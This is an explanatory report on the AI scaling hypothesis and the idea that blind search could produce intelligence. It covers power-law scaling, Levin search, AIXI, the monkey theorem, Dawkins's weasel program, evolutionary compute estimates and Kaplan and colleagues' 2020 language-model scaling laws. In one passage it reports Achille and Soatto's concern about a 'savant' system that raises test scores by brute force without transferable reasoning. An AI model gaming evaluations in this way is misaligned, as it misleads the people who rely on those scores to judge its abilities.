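# The scaling hypothesis in AI and the idea that long enough random search produces intelligence

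## What do the scaling hypothesis and the enumeration picture claim?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems grow more capable as their developers give them more computing power, more data and more adjustable parts, without any new theory of how thinking works. In a well-known version, Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argued that intelligence is what simple units and simple learning rules produce when they run on varied enough experience at a large enough scale. Gwern was responding to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was 117 times larger than its predecessor and could pick up a new task from a few written examples. Companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into the infrastructure to train and run such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

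Some people mistake the scaling hypothesis for the claim that a computer trying enough possibilities must eventually find an intelligent one by luck, much as a monkey hitting typewriter keys forever would eventually type Shakespeare. This report calls that claim the enumeration picture. People confuse the two because both imply that more computation will bring results, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

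### The basic terms

A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells. When the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. Over many adjustments, the network learns to do a task, such as recognising a face or finishing a sentence, without anyone writing rules for it. The connection strengths, along with some other numbers adjusted in training, are the network's parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3 has 175 billion.

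Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. D stands for the number of tokens in the training text. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

Compute, or C, is the arithmetic used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute rises with both the model's size, N, and the number of training tokens, D, because a bigger model does more arithmetic for each token.

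Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually takes the most compute. The model starts with random parameters and repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the parameters a little to make the true tokens more probable. People don't need to label the text, because the correct answer is whichever token comes next. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example of "the cat jumped on the", where a predictor can already infer a good deal about the next word from the words so far. A large run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

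Loss is the score in this exercise, and lower is better. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and compute −log p, which information theorists call the surprise. The loss is the average over all n tokens of a test text:

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

When the logarithm is base 2, loss is measured in bits. A model that gave the true token a probability of one half scores 1 bit on it, one that gave it one eighth scores 3 bits, and one that was certain of it scores 0. Researchers measure loss on text that they held back from training, so that memorising the training text does not help. Some papers instead report perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as unsure.

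Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pretraining. The model tries something, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and the algorithm makes that behaviour more likely if it earned a reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a checker, a procedure for verifying answers, such as a proof checker or a test suite.

Developers can also apply compute after training, each time someone uses the model. So-called reasoning systems, for example, write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from training done after pretraining and from compute applied during use. The scaling hypothesis took shape earlier, when gains came mostly from larger models and longer pretraining.

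### How to read a power law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or some other score, from N, D or C. Most scaling laws are power laws, which have the form y = axᵏ. For example, the area of a square is its side to the power 2, so doubling the side multiplies the area by four, whatever the square's size. For loss, k is negative, so multiplying N, D or C by a fixed factor always shrinks the loss by a fixed factor.

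Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + k log x, the equation of a straight line with slope k. This is why researchers nearly always plot scaling curves on log-log axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten. A bend in the line means that the power law has stopped holding.

The straight line can mislead a reader about cost. Early measurements on vision, language and audio tasks, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin review, gave exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.35, ten times the resources remove more than half of the loss. At −0.07 they remove about 15 per cent, and halving the loss takes roughly 20,000 times the resources. Both lines look equally orderly on the page. (Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known curves for language models in 2020.)

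### The weak and the strong scaling hypothesis

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split the scaling hypothesis in two. The weak form holds that test loss falls as a power law of training compute. Test loss is measurable, and this form would be false if the curve flattened out. The strong form holds that new cognitive abilities appear as loss falls. Advocates usually extend this to general intelligence, which is why people outside the field care about loss curves.

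A lower average surprise is not obviously a mental ability, and the usual argument connecting the two is about compression. A model cannot store every sentence it will be given, so to predict unseen text it has to find regularities that summarise the text it has seen. On this argument, the best summary of a regularity is a working model of whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, held that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it.

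Gwern illustrates this argument with the loss per character of English text. A predictor that knows nothing needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Associations between words ("Jefferson" makes "Washington" likelier) take it below 3, and at around 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task reach about 0.7. Most of the early progress therefore comes from simple statistics, while the last improvements require harder skills, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story or knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. These skills lower the loss only slightly. Gwern estimates that a model that always matches "she" to a woman's name beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character.

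This is a good argument that perfect prediction would take understanding, but a weaker one that training will get there, as Gwern concedes in comparing the reasoning to a magic trick. Learning the subtle regularities might take more text than exists, or a model might go on absorbing surface facts indefinitely. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because its loss was about what the earlier curve had predicted and it also had new abilities. But Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that those abilities would appear at that point. The pronoun example suggests that this is because a whole ability can change the loss by only 0.02 bits, so nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a model has acquired it. For a related reason, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that anyone can test the strong form as it stands.

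Gwern also writes of a "strong" and a "weak" scaling hypothesis but means different things by them than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin do. Gwern's strong version is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train larger copies of it. The weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece will then benefit from scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's terms are handier because they separate the measurement from what people infer from it.

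Both versions draw on an older observation about the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews seventy years of research and argues that building human knowledge into programs repeatedly helped at first and then held them back, while computation kept getting cheaper. Chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning displaced hand-built knowledge of vowels and edges. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation.

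Sutton's lesson compares ways of doing research. It gives reason to expect general methods to overtake hand-built ones, but it includes no formula for how quickly this will happen and does not guarantee that search and learning together will produce general intelligence.

### The enumeration picture and its three claims

Proponents of scaling have sometimes talked as if a system only needed enough time. Gwern quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying of a game-playing system that if it can explore, "it will learn, given enough time". Gwern's own explanation of why large networks work is that they contain a vast number of smaller sub-models, one of which is likely to solve the problem. Sutton ranks search equally with learning. A reader could conclude from these statements that scale works by trying everything.

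The idea that a long enough random search produces intelligence combines three claims. The existence claim is that the space being searched contains an intelligent program, such as a setting of a network's parameters that would behave intelligently. The arrival claim is that a long enough search will find it. The feasibility claim is that the search will succeed within the time, energy and money available.

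A solution can exist, and a long enough search can be certain to find it, even if the search needs more time or computing power than is available. Encryption relies on this. Anyone who tries every possible 128-bit key will find the right one, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, make the point for problem-solving in general. Suppose a checker can recognise a correct answer. Then a program that has learned nothing at all can solve any solvable problem by listing candidates until one passes, so a machine could prove theorems without ever studying mathematics. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the answer. A cleverer scheme, due to Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff, interleaves the running of all possible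 programs, and its running time T_U has a guaranteed limit:

T_U ≤ 2^ℓ × T_A

Here T_A is the time the best specialised solver would take on the problem, and ℓ is the length of that solver's description in bits. The guarantee holds for every problem of this kind, but the slowdown makes the method impractical as a route to general intelligence. A solver whose description takes only 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, already gives a factor of 10³⁰. Gwern raises the same objection to "universal" algorithms that solve AI in theory but would need computers bigger than the universe.

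Even the existence and arrival claims need conditions that the picture tends to leave out. Human brains show that intelligent systems are possible, but not that one fits inside a particular network of a particular size. A search is certain to reach an intelligent system only if every candidate keeps having a chance of being tried, and a procedure that settles into one region of the space may never leave it. The search also needs a way to tell when it has succeeded. A proof checker does that for proofs, but nobody has an equivalent for intelligence in general, and Achille and Soatto themselves call their restriction to checkable problems narrow.

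The time a search takes depends most on whether the results of earlier tries change which possibilities come next, as they do in a guided search but not in a blind one. Achille and Soatto quantify how much past data can help. The logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the data share with the solution, so each shared bit can halve the time. If the data held 90 of the 100 bits in the example above, the factor of 10³⁰ would shrink to about a thousand.

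On this account, learning makes search feasible, and a system that learns is moving away from enumeration. But Achille and Soatto also warn that, with enough compute and a reward signal, a system could raise its test scores by brute force without acquiring any reasoning that carries over to other problems. They call such a system a savant, and they recommend measuring success per unit of time or compute because accuracy alone cannot identify one. Some critics think this describes today's AI. In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) judge current systems comparable to brute-force enumeration on most complex tasks.

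### Where chance enters

Modern AI does use randomness in three places, one of which is pretraining. The parameters start at random values, and each update is computed from a random sample of the training text, so its direction is a noisy estimate of the best one. The updates are still guided, however, because the loss determines which way to move each parameter.

Another is exploration in reinforcement learning, where a model has to try actions without knowing what reward they will bring. A clear example is OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2018), a set of five networks that started with random parameters and learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. A player has about 1,000 valid actions at each step and takes some 20,000 steps in a game, so there are around 10^60,000 possible sequences of moves for a single player. OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of games a day, or roughly two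 million games of average length, which is a negligible fraction of the possible sequences. Yet its characters went from wandering aimlessly in the first games to following basic human strategies within days, and the system went on to beat amateur teams.

Training depended heavily on the rewards. OpenAI rewarded intermediate signs of progress such as kills and wealth. When the team rewarded a simpler one-against-one version based only on whether it won or lost, it trained about ten times more slowly and reached a lower level. OpenAI concluded that existing algorithms could do more than researchers had believed "at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring". The enumeration picture assumes that sufficient scale is enough without a reasonable way of exploring.

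Chance also affects a trained model's answers. The model produces probabilities, so the same question can yield a different answer each time, and a developer can draw many answers and keep one that passes a checker. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a form of search, in which a wider set of candidates is more likely to include a good one. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) sets out to explain experiments in which Brown and colleagues drew k independent attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. The share of problems that at least one attempt solves is called coverage. Independent attempts are closer to the monkey at the typewriter than anything in training is, because a failed attempt has no effect on the next. Unlike the monkey, however, the model has tendencies already shaped by pretraining.

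Researchers test these three uses of chance separately because a result about one does not carry over to the others. For pretraining, they compare gradient descent with drawing parameters at random. For reinforcement learning, they compare what a model can do after training with what it could already do occasionally before training. For repeated sampling, they measure how many attempts it takes to solve a problem and how that number changes with a better model.

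## What would blind search need to find an intelligent program?

The idea that long enough random search produces intelligence starts from the theorem that a monkey typing at random forever will produce Shakespeare with probability 1. The proof takes only a few lines and also shows how long this would be expected to take.

### The monkey theorem and its arithmetic

Suppose the keyboard has K keys and the monkey is equally likely to press any of them each time. A particular text of L characters then has a chance of p = (1/K)ᴸ on a single attempt, since the monkey has to get every character right in turn. It fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails n times running with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is therefore

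P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Because p is greater than zero, 1 − p is less than one, so (1 − p)ⁿ approaches zero as n grows. P(n) therefore approaches 1, however small p is. The average wait is 1/p attempts, which is Kᴸ.

The proof relies on p staying the same. If the monkey's chance were 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the chances would add up to only 1/2, and it could easily type forever without success. The arrival claim therefore depends on every candidate keeping a chance that doesn't shrink like this.

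In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins reduced the monkey's task to typing one line of *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar has 27 keys. There are therefore 27²⁸ possible lines of that length, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, which is about 35 times the number of possible 128-bit encryption keys.

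Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, estimated what chimpanzees typing at random could produce before the heat death of the universe, which they assumed is 10¹⁰⁰ years away. They assumed a constant workforce of 200,000 chimpanzees, each pressing one of 30 keys every second. A single chimpanzee has about a 5 per cent chance of typing "bananas" in its working life, and the workforce would almost certainly type "I chimp, therefore I am" at some point. But the workforce's chance of producing the children's book *Curious George*, which has about 1,800 words, is roughly 10^−15,042, and its chance of producing all of Shakespeare is roughly 10^−7,448,253. In total, the chimpanzees would make about 6 × 10¹¹² keystrokes, which is enough to expect a given text of 76 characters to appear.

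Arthur (2026) points out in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that adding searchers makes little difference, because the length of text a blind search can expect to find grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. With 26 letters, a billion attempts find a sequence of about 6 letters. A billion searchers making a billion attempts each find one of about 12. Arthur uses this to argue against the idea that, with roughly 10¹² stars in the Milky Way, a planet with a self-regulating climate was bound to turn up by luck. By the same arithmetic, multiplying the number of attempts by 10¹² adds only eight or nine letters.

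### Levin search

A program is also a string of symbols, so a blind search can look for programs in the same way. This is easier than looking for Shakespeare in one respect, because many different programs do the same job and a short program can have a very long output. A few lines of code can print a million digits of π, which a monkey would have to type correctly one by one. But some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. A search that runs each candidate to the end before starting the next will get stuck on the first one that never stops.

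Leonid Levin's universal search, whose time limit appeared in the previous section, avoids this by running all programs in turn and giving the shorter ones more time. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, set it out in phases:

1. In phase i, take every program of at most i bits.
2. Run each one for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, where ℓ is its own length in bits.
3. Give any output to a checker, and stop if it passes.
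4. Otherwise go on to phase i + 1, which doubles the time for every program.

In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total for phase i to at most 2^i steps. If a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, it gets enough time once 2^(i−ℓ) reaches t, and that phase takes about 2^ℓ × t steps in total. The factor of 2^ℓ arises because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs of that length.

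Schaul and Schmidhuber use the example of a 50-bit solver. If the solver could finish a job in one second, the search would take about 36 million years. Nobody knows how long the shortest intelligent program is. If it were one megabyte, much smaller than many phone photos, the search would take about 10^2,400,000 times as long as the program itself.

The usual remedy is to build knowledge into the search. Schaul and Schmidhuber assigned short codes to programs they expected to be useful, and tried this on a hundred logic puzzles, half of which had no solution. Their search split its time between a fast method that never stops on an unsolvable puzzle and a slower method that handles both kinds. By design, it could never take more than three times as long as the better of the two, but it was choosing between methods that people had already invented. They note that reducing the slowdown requires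 a more biased, less general language.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter replaced the factor of 2^ℓ with a factor of five in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His method searches mathematical proofs for programs that provably solve the problem and run fast, and it spends most of its time on the fastest one found so far. It also has a fixed startup time, which Hutter calls tremendous and which doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof. The method requires an exact statement of the problem, and nobody has stated the problem of building intelligence that exactly.

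### AIXI and AIXItl

AIXI is Hutter's attempt to supply one. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that works in cycles: it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It does not know the rules of its world, so it considers every program q that could have generated what it has observed so far. Each q has a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. A policy p is a complete rule for choosing actions, and its value is the weighted sum of the future rewards it would earn in all these worlds:

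V(p) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × (future reward of p in world q)

AIXI always follows the policy with the highest value. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. But no computer can run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many programs, including ones that never stop.

AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. Its designer limits each program to l bits in length and t steps of computing per cycle. Before it starts, AIXItl writes out every string of a chosen length, l_P, and picks out those that validly prove that some program never overestimates its own future reward. It keeps the proven programs that are within the length limit and runs all of them in every cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward to come, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, AIXItl could always end up following a useless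 program that gave enormous estimates.

Hutter's theorem guarantees that AIXItl does at least as well as any program that is within the limits and has such a proof, measured by the reward each can justify expecting. If a program of l bits is as intelligent as a person, needs only t steps per cycle and has a short enough proof, AIXItl will match it, even if nobody ever learns which program it is. The theorem assumes the existence claim, that there is an intelligent program, and derives a form of the arrival claim from it.

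Each cycle takes 2^l × t steps. Even if programs are only 1,000 bits long, about the length of this sentence, this multiplies the running time by 10³⁰¹. The search for proofs before the first cycle takes about l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, which Hutter expects to be much larger still, because a proof about a program is normally longer than the program. A program that acts well is excluded if it cannot justify its estimates with a short proof. Hutter thinks a direct implementation is possible, at best, in toy worlds.

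### Recognising success

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) describes running every program as the well-known idea of the typing monkeys. He says the difficult part is selecting the program with the best output.

Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" (1941) is about this difficulty. The library holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, 80 characters to a line and 25 different symbols, which makes about 10^1,834,097 books. They include an accurate catalogue of the library, but also vast numbers of false catalogues and supposed refutations of the accurate one, and the librarians cannot tell which is which. Numbering the books would not help, because a typical book's number would be as long as the book, and a reader who knew the right number would already know the text.

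The problem doesn't arise in the monkey theorem because the experimenter already has a copy of Shakespeare to compare with. *Infinity in computable probability* (McKubre-Jordens and Wilson, 2020) considers an experimenter who knows only the length of the works, and who would therefore have to list every text of that length and could say only that Shakespeare was somewhere in the list. Removing the ungrammatical texts would shorten the list without identifying the right one.

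A blind search for intelligence needs a test for it, and the search will find whichever passing program takes the least computation to reach. Suppose the test is 100 yes-or-no questions. A program that prints the correct answers needs little more than 100 bits, so Levin search would probably stop there, long before it reached an intelligent program of a million bits. A longer test, or one with new questions each time, makes this less likely but increases the computation needed to check every candidate.

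Without a test for intelligence, the search would rely on someone noticing intelligence when it appears, which has its own problems. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) discusses simulated worlds in which the designer sets only basic rules, similar to physics, and leaves evolution to start by itself. In a large simulation, it may be hard to notice even that something has begun to copy itself, and any intelligence that followed might look nothing like an animal's.

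### What the weasel program changes

Dawkins used the line from *Hamlet* to show how much easier a search becomes when it keeps partial successes. His "weasel" program starts with 28 random characters. It makes many copies with occasional random errors, selects the copy closest to the target, and copies that one to make the next generation. In the three runs Dawkins reported, the program reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. At a hundred copies per generation, 43 generations would take 4,300 attempts, compared with 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ possible lines.

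The changes are as random as the monkey's keystrokes, but the search is now guided. Arthur shows that the gain does not depend on breeding or large numbers, using a single combination lock with 23 lettered wheels (the same phrase without spaces). If someone spins all the wheels once a second and the lock opens only when every letter is right, the expected wait is about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait is about a minute and a half. If the wheels must also be solved in a fixed order, it is about ten minutes. With L wheels and b letters on each, blind search takes bᴸ spins, the fixed order takes about b × L, and the free order takes about b × (ln L + 0.58).

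Arthur calls the process cumulative selection and names three conditions for it. The system has to vary at random, some states have to last longer than others, and each new state has to be about as durable as the one before it. A blind search meets only the first two, because it starts over each time. If wheels that are already right slip more often than some threshold, the search loses progress as fast as it makes it and becomes effectively blind again.

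*There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) applies similar arithmetic to a whole genome. It assumes 20,000 genes, each with about a 1-in-40 chance per round of producing a better version. The wait would be about 40^20,000 rounds if all the genes had to improve in the same round, but around 400 if selection keeps each improvement. The paper notes that real populations lose some good mutations by chance, so the true wait with selection would be longer, but no such correction would bring it anywhere near 40^20,000 rounds.

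The weasel program is given its target phrase in advance, whereas evolution has no target, as Dawkins and Arthur both say. A more serious limitation is that the program rewards every correct letter. Arthur compares two ways of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. The change is easy if any string is allowed along the way, but if every step must be a real word, the player needs a path such as HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, and some pairs of words have no such path. Cumulative selection is fast only where partial solutions already work better than nothing. Arithmetic cannot settle whether intelligence can be reached this way, because the answer depends on the nature of intelligence.

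### Evolution as evidence

Mutation and natural selection together produced human brains, even though mutation is not directed toward intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued from this that engineers should be able to produce intelligence too.

A rough count shows that evolution was not a blind search. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites an estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. DNA has four letters, so 10⁴⁰ blind guesses can be expected to find a particular sequence of about 66 letters, while the human genome has about three billion.

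Shulman and Bostrom then estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the process. They started from the 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and generously gave each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. Adding other animals brings this to 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would then take a computer that performs between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, with the range allowing for very simple and very detailed models of a neuron. (The operations per neuron that they list would put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. If computers kept improving tenfold every 6.7 years, a century of improvement would multiply that by 10¹⁵, only just reaching the bottom of the range.

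An engineer could certainly search more efficiently than evolution, but nobody knows by how much. Much of evolution went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, "for aught we know". The search could also need more computation than estimated, because the estimate covers only nervous systems and leaves out bodies and the world around them. Testing each candidate would also take a lot of computation, since a simulated brain may have to grow up and learn before anyone can judge it. Hannun points out that a child learns fast but starts from a genome that took nearly four billion years to form, about 10⁹ times longer than the learning itself. In Hannun's view, most of the computation behind human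 intelligence took place before birth, so AI researchers should work more on evolutionary methods.

These estimates all assume that Earth was a typical planet, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that it might have been extraordinarily lucky. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1,000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result. If intelligence is that rare, repeating Earth's evolution once on a computer would almost certainly fail, and the compute estimate would be far too low.

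How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. This makes it more likely that intelligence evolves easily, by a factor of up to 10^1,000 in the example. But the same rule makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided one starts by giving that idea any chance at all. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will find such conclusions too strong to draw from so little evidence. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. Every intelligent being finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so on this view that fact alone is not evidence of how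 hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

Intelligence that evolved outside the human line is still informative, because our existence as observers did not depend on it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to develop memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines also split from ours long ago, became intelligent independently too. This makes it unlikely that the step from a worm's nervous system to an octopus's required extraordinary luck.

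Luck could still have played a part both earlier and later in evolution. These animals all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and that kind of nervous system evolved only once on Earth. No other species has independently reached human-level intelligence, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that can't be extended that far, much as a chess program's methods can't be extended to other tasks. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on the self-sampling assumption, the evolutionary record is still compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. They also think the record rules out many specific reasons why it might be so hard, and should therefore make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

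## What did Kaplan and colleagues measure in 2020?

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of widely varying sizes at OpenAI and measured how well each predicted text it had never seen. Their curves became the best-known evidence for the weak scaling hypothesis, which holds that loss (prediction error) keeps falling predictably as compute grows. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on evolution by repeating it with ten times the resources.

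### A forerunner at Baidu

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) had already reported power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, trained leading models of the time on part of a dataset, roughly doubling the share each time. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

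For models that predict the next word, loss was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.066. Most earlier theory had predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1. Ten times the data therefore reduces the loss by 14 per cent, whereas an exponent of −0.5 would reduce it by about two thirds. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper, and two different kinds of network had almost the same slope.

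Hestness and colleagues expected any such curve to have three parts. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With more data, its error falls as a power law, until it reaches a floor that no amount of data removes. They did not see this floor in any of their real tasks. Another earlier paper, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), covered model size as well as data. Kaplan and colleagues added compute and concentrated on language.

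### The experiment

Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained Transformers, networks in which each layer can draw on any earlier token in the passage. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters, which convert each token and its position into a list of numbers. When the team counted those too, models of the same size but different depths had noticeably different losses, whereas leaving them out put nearly all the models on one line when loss was plotted against parameter count.

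The training text, WebText2, came from web pages linked on Reddit. Each link needed at least three points from other users, a rough sign that somebody found the page interesting. The collection had about 20 million documents containing 23 billion tokens, of which the team held back 660 million for testing. To study the effect of scarce data, they also trained on subsets as small as 22 million tokens. A standard run made 250,000 updates to the parameters, each based on about half a million tokens, so a run on the full collection went through the data nearly six times.

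The score was the loss on the held-out text, in nats. A nat is the unit of surprise when the logarithm is natural, and equals about 1.44 bits. The models chose among 50,257 possible tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would score 10.8 nats.

To estimate compute, the team counted about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. This gives

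C ≈ 6 × N × (number of tokens processed)

They reported compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

### The three laws

Each law describes what happens when only one resource limits the model. For the first, the team trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until they had almost stopped improving. For the second, they trained a single network of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling. For the third, they found the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach with a given amount of compute.

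The compute law needed a correction because the team had used the same batch size, the number of tokens used for each update, in most runs. Very large batches waste compute, since beyond a certain size extra tokens hardly improve the estimate of which way to move the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues therefore calculated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches, which changed the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050.

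| What grows | Fitted loss, in nats | Effect of ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower | about 1,500 times |
| Optimally used compute (C, in petaFLOP/s-days) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower | about 1,000,000 times |

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The same law predicts a loss of about 4.0 nats per token for a model with a million parameters and about 2.4 for one with a billion. These losses are equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from about 55 and 11 equally likely options, respectively.

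Loss falls most slowly with compute, which has the smallest exponent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute, and halving it again would take another factor of a million. The large constants at the top of each fraction depend on how the researchers divided the text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

The fits held over about eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data. Kaplan and colleagues also tried other curves, such as logarithms, but power laws matched the results much better. Runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with losses within about 0.02 to 0.05 nats of each other, which would be surprising if getting a good model were a matter of luck.

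GPT-3 soon provided a test of the compute law outside the range of the original runs. It had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) later reported a fitted exponent of 0.048 with the GPT-3 results.

### How model size and data combine

In practice, developers have to choose N and D together. Kaplan and colleagues joined the first two laws in one formula:

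L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are the matching constants. The equation reduces to the law for parameters when data is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the law for data when parameters are unlimited, because the first term does. When both are limited, the larger term dominates, so a developer who increases only one resource soon gains very little.

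Fitting the formula to all the runs at once gave slightly different values: α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. With these values, a model with a billion parameters would reach a loss of 2.32 nats if trained on unlimited text, 2.37 on 22 billion tokens and 2.62 on 2.2 billion. Making the model ten times larger without adding to the 2.2 billion tokens would lower the loss only to 2.55. The larger model can learn more, but it begins to overfit, learning accidental patterns in its training text that do not carry over to new text.

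To keep overfitting negligible, the dataset size D has to grow in proportion to N^0.74, where N is the model size. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times the data. The formula fitted well except on the smallest subset, where the model had seen all the text after 40 updates.

Kaplan and colleagues chose the shape of the formula partly on theoretical grounds. It had to reduce to the two separate laws, and changing how text is split into tokens could only rescale the loss. They also assumed that overfitting shrinks in proportion to 1/D when data is plentiful, but admitted that they would not have trusted this argument without the measurements. *Skaling* (2026) returns to their way of joining the two terms and combines it with newer exponents. On one collection of training runs, the resulting formula predicts the loss of larger models with about a third of the error of the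 formula that had replaced theirs.

### How to spend a larger budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. To find the best compromise, Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula, for models with plenty of data that stop after S updates:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss that would remain if training went on indefinitely, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. Doubling the number of updates cuts the second term by about 40 per cent, while doubling the model's size cuts the first by only 5 per cent. After a fairly short run, little of the remaining loss comes from stopping early, so further compute is better used on a larger model.

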